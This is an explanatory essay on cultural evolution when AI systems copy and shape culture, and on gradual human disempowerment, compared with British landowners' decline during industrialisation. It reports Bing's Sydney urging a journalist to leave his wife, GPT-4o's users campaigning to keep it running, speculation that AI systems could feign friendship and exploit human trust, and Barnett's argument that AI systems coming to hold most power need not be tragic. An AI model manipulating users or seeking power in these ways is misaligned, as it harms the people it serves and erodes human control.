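The main dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, is about how to build theories of cultural evolution, and much less about whether it matters. One difficulty is that ideas, unlike genes, often change as they pass from one person to the next. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 allows for this:

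$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ measures some feature of a variant, such as how strongly a moral rule favours people over machines, and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in the average of that feature. $w$ is the number of copies a variant leaves in the next round, and $\bar w$ is the average of $w$. The average of $z$ changes for two reasons. Variants with more of the feature may leave more copies, which makes the covariance positive. Copiers may also alter the feature as they copy, which the last term measures.

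The last term matters when machines reword what they pass on. Suppose each news article is scored for how alarming it is, every article produces the same number of copies, and each retelling adds two points to the score. The covariance is zero because no article is copied more than another, but the average score still rises by two points each round.

If copying is faithful and groups are of equal size, the equation also divides selection into a part between groups and a part within them:

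$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w_g,z_g)+\operatorname{E}_g\big[\operatorname{Cov}(w_{ig},z_{ig})\big]$$

The subscript $g$ stands for a group's average and $ig$ for a member of that group. Suppose there are two villages of 100 people. In one, 80 people follow a custom of helping others, and in the other 20 do. Everyone gains from living among helpers, but helping leaves the helper worse off than a non-helper in the same village. In the helpful village, a helper leaves 1.7 copies of their custom and a non-helper leaves 1.8. In the other village, a helper leaves 1.1 and a non-helper 1.2. The share of helpers falls in both villages, from 80% to 79% and from 20% to 19%. But the helpful village grows much faster, so the share of helpers in the two villages together rises from 50% to 54%.

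If the same 100 helpers are spread evenly, both villages do equally well and the share of helpers falls to 48%. Group selection works only while groups differ. Neither version of the equation includes anyone's welfare, so whether selection favours good customs depends on who copies and what happens to communities that choose badly.

### Why ruinous customs used to die out

Until recently, every cultural variant needed people to remember, practise and teach it, which limited how harmful a culture could become. A variant that killed its followers or stopped them from having children needed a steady supply of converts. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, lasted for generations by converting adults and raising orphans. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century, and only a handful remain.

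Communities that adopted ruinous customs also tended to fail. Neighbours with better customs outgrew them, conquered them or persuaded them to change. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, David Duvenaud gave the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected sex and violence. They are an awkward example, because only their spiritual elite took the strict vows, and a crusade and the Inquisition destroyed the movement. Their defeat shows that they could not survive hostile neighbours, but it does not show that their customs made people's lives worse.

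Group selection offered people little protection. Assadi's example is the spread of farming. On a popular account, farmers displaced hunter-gatherers because farming yields more calories per unit of land, so farming communities had more people and therefore more fighters. But farming also brought slavery, much more infectious disease and, on this view, a worse life. Farming could spread this way without anyone wanting a world of farms. If the account is right, competition between communities favoured cultures that could feed, defend and reproduce themselves, and people were happy only where happiness helped with that or did not get in the way.

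The economist Robin Hanson thinks even this limited protection has largely gone, for reasons unrelated to AI. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he argues that cultures stay adaptive only if there is enough variety and selection to outweigh random change and keep up with a changing environment. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and their elites now share much of a single world culture. Famine and war destroy fewer societies than they used to. Activists also change norms quickly, for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. Hanson calls the result cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that he sees falling birth rates as a sign of it.

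The village example makes the mechanism plausible, because group selection stops when the groups merge. The evidence from birth rates is weaker, because people may have fewer children just because they prefer to and now can. Hanson replies in *Our Big Oops* that people who don't care about being adaptive should care anyway, because maladaptive lineages disappear, along with anything else those people wanted to achieve through their descendants. He sees no easy remedy. Restoring selection would mean letting cultures fail again, and the alternative is to replace cultural evolution with something else.

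### What changes when machines do the copying

The cultural drift Hanson describes weakens the penalty for communities with bad customs. Machines could also remove the need for people to carry ideas. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can store an idea, rephrase it and pass it to other models without any person adopting it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Variant A suits people and variant B suits machines. In each round, people copy A at a rate of 1.1 and B at 1.0, while machines copy A at 1.0 and B at 1.3. If machines do a share $m$ of all copying, the overall rates are

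$$w_A = 1.1 - 0.1m, \qquad w_B = 1 + 0.3m$$

B spreads when $w_B$ exceeds $w_A$, which happens once $m$ is above 0.25. If $q$ is B's share of the culture, the Price equation gives

$$\Delta q = \frac{q(1-q)(0.4m-0.1)}{\bar w}$$

People prefer A throughout, but A wins only while machines do less than a quarter of the copying. Above that share B wins, and it spreads faster the more copying machines do. If B starts at 1% of the culture, it needs about 248 rounds to reach half when machines do 30% of the copying, about 51 rounds when they do 50%, and about 18 when they do all of it.

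The threshold is $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the strength of people's preference for A and $b$ is the strength of machines' preference for B. If machines preferred B by only 0.01 instead of 0.3, they would have to do 91% of the copying before B gained ground. If they preferred A, as people do, there would be no threshold. The danger therefore depends less on machines' share of the copying than on whether their preferences differ from people's. Today's models learn from human writing and ratings, which is a reason to expect their preferences to resemble people's in many respects.

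Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would gradually weaken this resemblance. They expect machines to displace people in artistic creation and even companionship, because they will be cheaper, always available and better at giving each person what holds their attention. Machines would also become an audience, so some culture would no longer have to appeal to humans. Cultural evolution would speed up too. If each round of copying takes a human generation of 25 years, people have nearly 1,300 years to notice a bad custom before 51 rounds have passed. They would have less than two months if each round took a day. Machines can try out thousands of versions of a message in that time, while schools, laws and habits of scepticism take years to adapt.

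"Sydney" is an example of culture that begins with a machine. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, produced messages declaring love for a New York Times journalist and urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft had not intended to create such a character and soon restricted the chatbot, but journalists and users had already published many transcripts. Later models learned from those texts, and some can imitate Sydney.

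Much of Sydney's spread still depended on people sharing transcripts they found funny or alarming. Developers then collected web text in bulk, which picked up the character without anyone having to choose it. Restricting the original chatbot did not remove Sydney from that text, so a variant that started in one company's product could outlast the product and appear in competitors' models.

Duvenaud gives an example involving stronger feelings. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, but many users had become attached to it and protested so loudly that the company brought it back. Duvenaud concedes that this was not disempowerment, since people wanted the model and got it. The case interests him because an attachment nobody had planned led people to campaign for resources to keep a particular AI system running. In evolutionary terms, GPT-4o survived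 because it had attracted users who would defend it.

### Whether people's choices would still decide

The AI researcher Tom Davidson objects that even if AI systems write the best books and make the best films, people may still be the customers, and then their preferences will determine what gets made. The worked example also depends on who pays, because machine copying needs computers and electricity. If people own the computers, they can stop paying for variants they dislike, and cultural disempowerment would mostly be a consequence of economic disempowerment.

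Duvenaud accepts that human-friendly culture will have a market as long as people have money. He expects that market to become a small niche within a much larger and faster machine economy, which could overrun it. This reply works only if machines or their owners come to control most spending, so it partly concedes Davidson's point. His example of short videos is a better reply, because it shows how people can choose freely at every step and still get a culture that few of them would choose as a whole. Viewers often regret the time they spend on these videos, and producers know they are making clickbait, but a producer who switches to something more worthwhile loses the audience.

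Music offers a test, because the French streaming service Deezer tracks how much of the music it receives is AI-generated. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Deezer (2025) told investors that by November the figure was more than 50,000, or 34% of all deliveries. It was almost 75,000 in April 2026, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) put it at about 90,000 in June, when AI tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days. Deezer's October figures were almost the same.

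AI music's share of listening is much smaller than its share of uploads. AI tracks account for between 1% and 3% of streams, and 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In this kind of fraud, software typically plays the tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. Genuine plays of AI music therefore make up less than 0.5% of all streams. Machines have passed the example's 25% threshold if an upload counts as a copy, but they are far below it if only a person's listening counts.

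Taste explains part of this. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, mainly because some people who had viewed it positively came to view it negatively. About a third of respondents were indifferent. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music and 52% did not want it in the main charts.

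But Deezer credits the low share of listening to its own policies of labelling AI tracks, keeping them out of its recommendations and paying nothing for fraudulent streams. The Star reports that on Spotify, a rival service, AI bands have drawn millions of streams without listeners learning how the music was made. So the Deezer figures show that people's preferences can still decide what gets heard when a company tells listeners what they are hearing and stops promoting the machine-made version. They are a poor guide to what happens when a company does neither. The fraud is also a small example of machine-made culture played to bots, and it grew because it was profitable.

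### When people copy the machines back

Models also influence their users. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues transcribed about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often than earlier trends would predict. Some of them may have been reading scripts that a chatbot had polished, which would be a less interesting form of influence than a change in how people talk. The words are harmless, but a shift in values that spread in the same way would be much harder to detect than a change in wording, which is easy to count.

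Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied the full loop, in which AI models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back, and then learn from people again. Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and $N-1$ users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and tells the AI their current estimate and how sure they are of it. The AI pools these reports and tells everyone the result.

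The trouble is double counting. Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion. They become more confident, the AI learns this, and it returns their confidence to them again. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each user's report and $\lambda_2$ the weight users give to the AI's. The recycled confidence grows without limit when

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

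Below this threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above it, real evidence still accumulates steadily, but recycled evidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs it, so any error the group made early on becomes permanent.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition fairly weak. With 100 users, it is enough for the AI and its users to give each other's reports slightly more than a tenth of their stated weight. However, this assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their reports instead, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the condition would reduce to $\lambda_2 > 1$, so beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. They also note that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. The model leaves out conversations between users, fact-checking, and anything the AI learns from sources other than people.

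The team then ran a simulation with 100 artificial users, played by the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The users held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the users' opinions converged near one extreme of the initial range. In one case, two opposing camps held almost identical opinions after 200 rounds. The result is suggestive at best, because the instructions told the simulated users how far to trust the authority, and language models may change their opinions more readily than people do.

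Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. In their main test, which covered concepts to do with morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

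Qiu and colleagues found more support by looking at the dates when the website switched to an updated model. Most other influences on users change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on such a date points to the update as the cause. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between individual users, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as early and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The models in the study are also several generations old.

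They measured a loss of variety, which is different from the spread of variants that suit machines but connected to it. In the Price equation, selection depends on covariance, which is zero when every variant is the same. If a population's opinions converged and the shared opinion turned out to be harmful, few alternatives would be left to spread. Conformity within each village once kept villages different from each other, but if one model advised most of the world and favoured popular views, it would extend that conformity to the whole world.

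### Growth and the norms that put people first

Many values that favour ordinary people have spread partly because they were economically useful. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries mainly because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. Tolerance let people with different religions trade and work together, and education made workers more productive. If machines did the work, these norms would lose their economic advantage, however much people still cherished them.

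Duvenaud also expects growth to work against such norms. From the point of view of the fastest-growing companies and governments, people who demand a large share of output without producing any are "meddlesome parasites". The institutions that gain from ignoring these demands would have money and clever machines to argue against them. They might call it "speciesist" to put people first, and Duvenaud imagines that advocating such policies could become illegal in practice. In one of his scenarios, a small community lives on an acre of land, and the rest of society comes to see this as criminally decadent because the energy it uses could run millions of artificial minds that seem more deserving. He returned to the subject in *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, a December 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute about how growth incentives shape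 culture and why aligning AI with humanity may become unpopular.

This prediction is untested, and it doesn't explain why people would adopt a belief that an institution may profit from. Most people have an obvious interest in rejecting the idea that they waste land. Duvenaud answers that as long as people's votes or vetoes matter, anyone who wants to expand has a reason to produce arguments, companions and characters that change their minds. Many people would hear those arguments from AI systems they talk to every day and have grown fond of, as GPT-4o's users had.

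The charge of speciesism might also be correct. If artificial minds can suffer or flourish, a culture that ignored their interests would make a serious moral mistake. Rob Wiblin raised this objection when he interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours. Duvenaud replied that people who stayed in control could decide to care about such minds, whereas competition by itself would produce the right answer only by lucky coincidence. The reply has some force because selection spreads a norm that gives an advantage, whether or not the norm is true. It is less convincing to someone who expects people to exploit artificial minds indefinitely.

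A related objection is that moral change has mostly been progress, so stopping it now would be a mistake. If people had permanently fixed their values a thousand years ago, they would have preserved much that now looks monstrous. Duvenaud calls this appearance of progress an optical illusion. Anyone who judges the past by present values will see it improve as it approaches the present, and the future may look as alien as the distant past. His argument depends on there being no moral facts independent of what people think. If there are such facts, moral beliefs might have been getting closer to them, as scientific beliefs have, but that still gives no reason to think selection for growth would continue the trend.

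Assadi calls the outcome that worries Duvenaud an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. One way this could happen is value erosion, in which those who care about fewer things get ahead, like firms that spend less than their rivals on anything but growth. Assadi mentions digital minds that compete for work and for the chance to be copied. Such minds might lose interest in music, or even stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them win. People have to judge such a future beforehand, because the minds that emerged would probably approve of their world.

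Such pressure seems remote to people in rich countries, where incomes are far above subsistence and a mistaken opinion rarely leaves anyone hungry. Hanson calls the present period a "dreamtime" for this reason. Assadi, like Epoch AI in its argument about wages, thinks slower technological progress could end it, especially if digital minds multiply fast. Hanson fears too little selection and Assadi fears too much, but they can both be right, because selection that kept human communities viable could remain weak while selection among machines became intense.

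Assadi sees three possible ways to prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements between independent powers, or technology that makes defence so easy that nobody has to match their rivals. He thinks an evolutionary future is unavoidable without at least one of these, though none guarantees success. Agreements can work without a ruler. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided the water into numbered zones and moved along by one zone every day, and neighbours soon confronted anyone who cheated. Rules for machine-made culture would be harder to enforce, because violations are harder to see and companies can't bind their rivals. Deezer, for example, can label its AI tracks but can't make Spotify do the same.

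### Could competition produce values that people would recognise?

Beren Millidge, who expects human owners to lose most of their wealth, is more hopeful about values. In a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Millidge disputed the idea that fierce competition makes all competitors identical and devoted only to growth. Plankton have competed for sunlight in a nearly uniform ocean for a very long time and are still enormously diverse. One reason is that when one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which wears down its advantage. By this argument, even agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow, would face rivals that had adapted to resist them.

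Millidge's other piece of evidence is human values. He argues that affection and friendship evolved because cooperating groups outcompeted isolated individuals, that curiosity and play helped animals explore, and that anger and envy deterred cheats. Ideas such as justice, duty and liberalism then extended cooperation to large societies. If competition produced these values in humans, it might produce them again among AI systems.

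Millidge sets demanding conditions. The parties need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They need to gain from trade, to communicate, and to meet again and remember who cheated. Cheating must be possible, or there is no need for norms against it. And thinking must take enough effort that following a simple rule such as "do not steal" works better than calculating the best moment to steal. He doubts that AI systems would meet all of these conditions. Some might be far stronger than the rest, able to read each other's minds, able to merge with their trading partners, or clever enough to work out every case afresh.

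Several people who replied to the published transcript thought the problem was more fundamental. One distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly because it is useful. People quickly drop habits they adopted for their usefulness when circumstances change. Children, for example, stop asking their parents for lifts once they can drive. A capable AI system could behave like a friend for as long as that was useful and then stop at once. On this view, an AI wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to do without real friendship, because ordinary people revise useful habits all the time.

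Another respondent accepted that machines might develop trust, reputation and coalitions, but saw no reason why these should include people. Companies have reputations and make agreements, the respondent argued, yet a world containing only companies would still be lifeless. A third pointed out that people cooperate with others of similar power but have treated other animals badly. Millidge agreed that competition does not reliably produce goodness and that cooperation among AI systems need not include people.

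That concession limits the argument. Diversity and cooperation may well survive fierce competition, but human influence depends on whether people have something to contribute to the coalitions that form, and in a post-labour economy their work would no longer count as a contribution. Millidge suggests making as many AI systems as possible share values that overlap with people's, so that the majority has a reason to restrain the rest, and connecting human brains directly to machines so that people can take part. One of his critics doubted that people would last long enough to benefit, because flexible, selfish and fast-copying systems would exploit human trust before any stable cooperation emerged.

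## British landowners during industrialisation

Britain's landowners are the nearest historical match for people who enter a post-labour economy owning almost everything. Around 1800 they held most of the country's largest fortunes and made its laws, and few of them had to work. Industrialisation then required huge investments in canals, factories and railways, which nobody was better able to afford. Beren Millidge uses this history to argue that owners of old capital lose out to owners of new capital. He points out that the aristocracy went from ruling society to being at best a minor player within one or two centuries. Revolutionaries destroyed the landed class in Russia and much of it in France, but nobody expropriated Britain's landowners outright, so their history is a better test of the effects of competition.

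### What landowners had around 1800

Peers and gentry made up about 1.4% of the population at the start of the nineteenth century, according to earlier historians' figures cited in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008). Yet the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners were 95% of the 189 people who died between 1809 and 1858 with more than £1 million. The economic historian Eric Jones reports that estates of over 10,000 acres covered a quarter of England by the 1870s, and that fewer than 5,000 people still owned more than half of all land in 1880.

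The same families dominated Parliament. Peers inherited their seats in the House of Lords, and landowners and their relatives filled most of the House of Commons, where a local patron could often choose a constituency's member.

A legal device called strict settlement kept estates whole. When an eldest son came of age or married, he and his father signed a deed that gave the estate to the father for life, then to the son for life, and then to the son's own eldest son, who was usually not yet born. Neither man could sell the land, because each had a right only to its income. When the grandson grew up, he would gain the power to break up the estate, but his father would then offer him an allowance in return for signing a new deed, which renewed the arrangement for another generation. Each deed also set fixed sums for widows, daughters and younger sons, and the holder often borrowed against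 the land to pay them.

Strict settlement stopped a reckless heir from gambling away the family estate, though he could still waste the rents and run up debts. But it also stopped the family from swapping farmland for something that earned more. Parliament relaxed this rule in 1882 by letting life holders sell settled land as long as trustees kept the proceeds for the family, but the best investments of the Industrial Revolution had appeared several decades earlier.

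### How landowners lost their lead

Most landowners grew richer during industrialisation, but merchants and industrialists grew richer faster, as Millidge's argument predicts. According to the economic historian Peter Lindert, the average gentleman's estate was worth more than three times the average merchant's or industrialist's in 1810, but 16% less than theirs by 1875. The ratio fell by about 2% a year, halving roughly every 35 years. Over much the same period, from 1790 to 1878, farm rents per acre tripled.

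Landowners' share of the very richest fell even faster. It dropped from 95% of millionaires in Rubinstein's earlier period to 7% of the 273 who died between 1900 and 1939. The midpoints of the two periods are 86 years apart, which gives a halving time of 23 years. The true halving time may be longer, because much of the evidence comes from probate, the official valuation of a dead person's property, which left out land under settlement until 1926.

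Landowners had already lost their lead when grain prices fell. Railways and steamships brought cheap American wheat to Britain from the 1870s, and by the mid-1890s the price of wheat had more than halved. Average rents fell by 27% between 1878 and 1910, though they were still more than twice their 1790 level. Rents fell further in grain-growing areas, including by 45% in about twenty years on the Holkham estate in Norfolk. Landowners' debt and family payments stayed fixed, so the income they had left fell by a larger proportion than their rents. An owner with £10,000 in rents and £5,000 in fixed payments would have had £5,000 to live on, and £2,300 after a 27% fall in rents.

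Landowners also lost political power in stages. Reform acts in 1832, 1867 and 1884 gave more men the vote, and Parliament took seats away from places that landowners controlled. Historians usually date the end of the landed majority in the Commons to the election of 1885. The Lords could still block any bill, and in 1909 they rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. After a long crisis, the Parliament Act of 1911 ended their power to block money bills and limited them to delaying most other bills for about two years.

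If each house of Parliament counts as half of landowners' power to make laws, they lost half of that power in the 53 years after the first reform act and most of the rest in the next 26. This measure is crude, because members can start voting against landowners' interests long before the membership of a house changes. The order of events is clearer, since merchants and industrialists had overtaken landowners in average wealth by 1875, about a decade before landowners lost their majority in the Commons.

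Losing control of taxation mattered because governments began to tax large inheritances heavily. In 1894 the Liberal chancellor William Harcourt introduced an estate duty with a top rate of 8%, which applied only to estates above £1 million. The top rate was 20% by the First World War, 40% in 1920 and 80% after the Second World War. For a family that pays once every thirty years, a tax of 8% slows the growth of wealth by less than 0.3 percentage points a year. A tax of 40% slows it by 1.7 points, nearly as much as the gap in growth rates that had ended landowners' lead, and a tax of 80% slows it by 5.4. These figures are upper limits, because few estates paid the top rate on everything and many families avoided the tax through trusts and gifts.

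Many landowners sold their land after the First World War. Farmers Weekly's *How farming suffered post-WW1 from government’s ‘great betrayal’* repeats the common claim that a quarter of the land in Britain changed hands between 1918 and 1922. The claim comes from the historian F. M. L. Thompson, who made it in 1963 about England only. David Cannadine compared the scale of the transfer to the Norman Conquest and the dissolution of the monasteries. John Beckett and Michael Turner have since argued that far less land changed hands.

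One firm sold more than half a million acres in a single year, so there was certainly a boom. But Thompson's figure of a quarter of England is about eight million acres, sixteen times that firm's annual sales, sold within about four years. This is possible, because other firms were busy too and many owners sold privately to their tenants, but it is a large total to infer from reports in the property press.

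A family that sold its land kept its wealth. Thompson put the return on land in the 1920s at about 3% a year and the return on securities at 7% or 8%, so a family could more than double its income by selling land and buying securities. But it lost its authority over tenants and villages, which had long been a source of political power. The sales are therefore better evidence that landowners lost influence than that they lost wealth.

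### How a taste for leisure could cost a class its lead

Landowners could have joined the new economy earlier, but few did. The historian François Crouzet studied the founders of large industrial businesses between 1750 and 1850. Only 2.3% came from the peerage and gentry, while 85% came from the middle class, which made up slightly under 30% of the population. Landowners with iron or coal on their estates mostly leased the works to tenants for a regular rent. This is a clear example of value leakage, since the tenants kept whatever the business earned above the rent.

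Doepke and Zilibotti trace this passivity to the way each class raised its children. In their model, parents care about their children's happiness and shape their tastes to suit the lives they are likely to lead. Leaving aside the effort of raising children, and the happiness parents get from how their children fare, a person's satisfaction over two periods of adult life is

$$(1-B)\,[\log c_1 + A(1-n_1)] + B\,[\log c_2 + A(1-n_2)]$$

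Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are consumption when young and when old, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the fractions of time spent working. $A$ is the taste for leisure. $B$ is patience, the weight the person gives to the later period. Parents can raise either one with some effort, and children also absorb part of their parents' attitudes without it.

Patience is useful to people whose income rises with age. In the model's simulation, an artisan earns 1 when young, while learning the trade, and 2 when old. A labourer earns about 1.4 in both periods. Nobody can save or borrow. People without any training in patience put a weight of $B = 0.4$ on old age. They are better off as labourers, since $\log 1.4 = 0.34$ while $0.4 \times \log 2 = 0.28$. Someone with $B = 0.6$ is better off as an artisan, which scores 0.42. Patient people therefore become artisans, and artisans have a reason to teach their children patience.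 Labourers and landowners have no such reason, because their incomes change little with age.

The taste for leisure depends on how much a person gains by working. A wage earner whose $A$ is at least 1 works for a fraction $1/A$ of the time. A landowner receives some rent without doing anything, and earns the rest only by supervising the estate. If the idle landowner would still get a share $s$ of the full rent, the best amount of work is

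$$n = \frac{1}{A} - \frac{s}{1-s}$$

or none at all if this is negative. With $A = 1.25$ and $s = 0.4$, the wage earner works 80% of the time and the landowner 13%. The size of the estate makes no difference. Parents whose children will have so much free time have good reason to teach them to ride, hunt and play music, which raises $A$ and makes them work even less.

In an economy that hardly changes, these habits do landowners little harm. Then a new technology arrives that lets anyone invest savings in a family business, which earns more if the owner works hard. In the simulation, artisans start investing at once because they are both patient and hard-working. Labourers and landowners invest nothing, and the artisans' descendants overtake the landowners. The model combines cultural transmission with market selection. Each class passes on the tastes that suit its livelihood, and when the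 economy changes, wealth shifts to the class whose tastes happen to make it save.

The winners eventually lose part of their advantage. An industrialist's grandchildren live largely on inherited capital, so their parents have the same reason as landowners to cultivate a taste for leisure in them. After a few generations in the simulation, their taste for leisure matches the landowners' and their businesses grow more slowly. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about the decline of a merchant family. The effect has some support. In a study of 1,149 British business leaders, the economic historian Tom Nicholas found that third-generation heirs did clearly worse than founders.

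A whole population living on dividends would be in the landowners' position. If the model is right, parents doing their best for their children could stop teaching them a work ethic, and the population could lose it. The model's account of patience applies less well to such a future because it depends on poor access to credit. Doepke and Zilibotti show that the link between occupation and patience disappears when people can freely borrow and lend.

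The evidence for the model is suggestive. Lack of time probably doesn't fully explain why estate owners avoided industry, because their younger sons, who had no estate to run, avoided it too. None of the Cambridge graduates of 1752 to 1849, most of whom came from landed families, went into business or banking, compared with about 7% in the following half-century. However, around 60% of the earlier graduates entered the Church, one of the main careers the university prepared them for, so they may not represent younger sons in general. Lack of technical skill is also a weak explanation for avoiding industry, because 22% of the industrialists' fathers were farmers.

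Doepke and Zilibotti also point to landowners' debts as a sign of impatience. One observer claimed in 1847 that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged. But strict settlement could have produced much of this debt even if landowners were patient. It required a landowner to pay his relatives large sums and forbade him to sell land to raise the money, so even a thrifty man might have had to borrow. It also made it hard for him to move his wealth from farmland into factory shares.

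Snobbery may also have been a cause, because a gentleman who went into trade risked losing the respect of his peers. Doepke and Zilibotti concede that such a norm is hard to distinguish from a personal taste for leisure, but they point out that gentlemanly habits spread to the middle class in the nineteenth century even though imitators gained no aristocratic privileges. All three causes probably contributed. Millidge's account is mostly about returns and information, and it leaves out the two cultural causes, taste and snobbery.

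### Families that stayed rich

Some landowners gained enormously from industrialisation. In the 1760s the Duke of Bridgewater built a canal to carry coal from his mines to Manchester. Other landowners collected a royalty on every ton of coal that a tenant dug, or sold strips of land to railway companies at high prices. The Grosvenor family, later dukes of Westminster, owned the fields on which builders put up Mayfair and Belgravia. These families did well because they already owned things that the new economy needed and nobody could make more of. Old capital does not always lose its value in an economic revolution, but landowners whose fields were only good for growing wheat could not profit in these ways.

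Cannadine found that from the 1880s some rich landowners also diversified, selling assets and buying shares in a wide range of companies. He still saw a general decline from the late 1870s, with a small number of very rich survivors. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) disputed that date, using the probate values of about 3,000 hereditary peers. It found no decline during the agricultural depression and no link between peers' wealth and farmland prices. Peers' wealth began to fall with those who inherited their titles in the early 1920s, and the fall broadly followed the decline in the share of wealth held by the rich in general.

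The lack of a link with farmland prices is weaker evidence than it seems. Bond and Morton left out settled land to keep their figures consistent over time, which excluded much of the property whose value had fallen. They argue that its effects would still appear, because rents from settled land became the holder's personal wealth. New peers also distort the average. Their earlier paper, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), found that businessmen who had recently become peers were much richer than the old landed peers, and that this wealth hid a decline between the wars. It dated the serious fall to the Second World War, two decades later than the 2024 paper did.

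Peers' wealth did eventually fall a long way. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers put the average at over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century and about £5 million later. If that fall lasted from about 1920 to 1970, peers' wealth halved about every 25 years. The share of British wealth held by the richest 1% fell more slowly, from about 70% around 1900 to under 20% in the early 1980s, halving every 45 years or somewhat less. Relative to average incomes, peers lost more than the rich in general. For every 1% by which the share of the richest 1% fell, peers' wealth fell by about 1.7%.

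Peers' average wealth began to recover in the 1980s and has returned to Victorian levels after inflation, though not relative to the size of the economy. Those who had kept their farmland benefited as its price rose at least sixfold between the 1930s and the 1970s. Beckett found that half of the large landowners still had all or much of their family's core estate in 1980. Peers' political power did not recover. The House of Lords Act 1999 removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the chamber, and in 2024 the government introduced a bill to remove the rest.

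Other rich families also declined slowly. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins (2014) followed 21,618 people with rare surnames. So few people had a surname such as Bazalgette or Angerstein that they could be treated as one large family. Clark and Cummins picked out the surnames whose holders left the most money when they died between 1858 and 1887, then measured how much later holders left. Those who died between 1999 and 2011 still left about 3.6 times as much as the average person.

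Clark and Cummins describe this persistence with a simple equation. Let $x_t$ be a family's underlying social status in generation $t$, measured as a distance from the average, and let $w_t$ be the logarithm of its wealth, also relative to the average. Then

$$w_t = x_t + e_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = b\,x_t + u_t$$

where $e_t$ and $u_t$ are luck. A comparison of individual fathers and children gives a link of only 0.4 to 0.5 between their wealth, because a lucky father does not pass on his luck. Averaging over everyone with the same surname cancels out most of the luck and reveals $b$, which is about 0.7 to 0.75. At 0.74, a family's advantage, measured in logarithms, halves every 2.3 generations, or about 70 years. Clark and Cummins found no sign that the decline sped up after governments introduced free schools and heavy inheritance taxes.

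In the same data, the holders of the rich surnames began with about 190 times the average wealth, on the study's logarithmic scale, and fell to less than four times the average, losing nearly all of their lead. Clark and Cummins also chose the surnames by wealth, whatever its source, and included bankers such as the Rothschilds. Their result shows that rich English families in general tended to stay fairly rich, but not whether landed families did better or worse than other rich families.

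Landowners as a class stopped being the richest group within a lifetime and lost control of the state within about a century. They never regained either position, though many of their descendants remained much richer than most people. This is compatible with Millidge's argument, which concerns shares of wealth and power, but it counts against a stronger version in which the old owners end up poor.

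### Whether a peaceful decline is a loss

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, draws an optimistic lesson from this history. He points out that the aristocracy was a collection of individuals, many of whom gained more from industrial growth than they lost through their class's fall in rank. Some invested in industry, while others did nothing and still lived better than their ancestors, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Millidge largely agrees with this part, and thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than to have been a powerful lord several hundred years ago.

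Barnett concludes that people could prosper in the same way while AI systems came to hold most of the world's wealth and power, and that this need not be a tragedy if it happened peacefully. He also makes a moral argument by comparing AI systems to children, whom people allow to grow up, gain legal freedoms and become powerful. He sees no good reason to refuse the same freedoms to an AI system with an equally sophisticated mind just because it is not biological.

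One reader doubted that AI systems could get rich from their work, as the aristocracy's rivals did, because competition might leave them nothing to save. Barnett answered that freed slaves had also started with almost nothing and gained some independence through wages, and that AI systems might earn more than their running costs while they were scarce.

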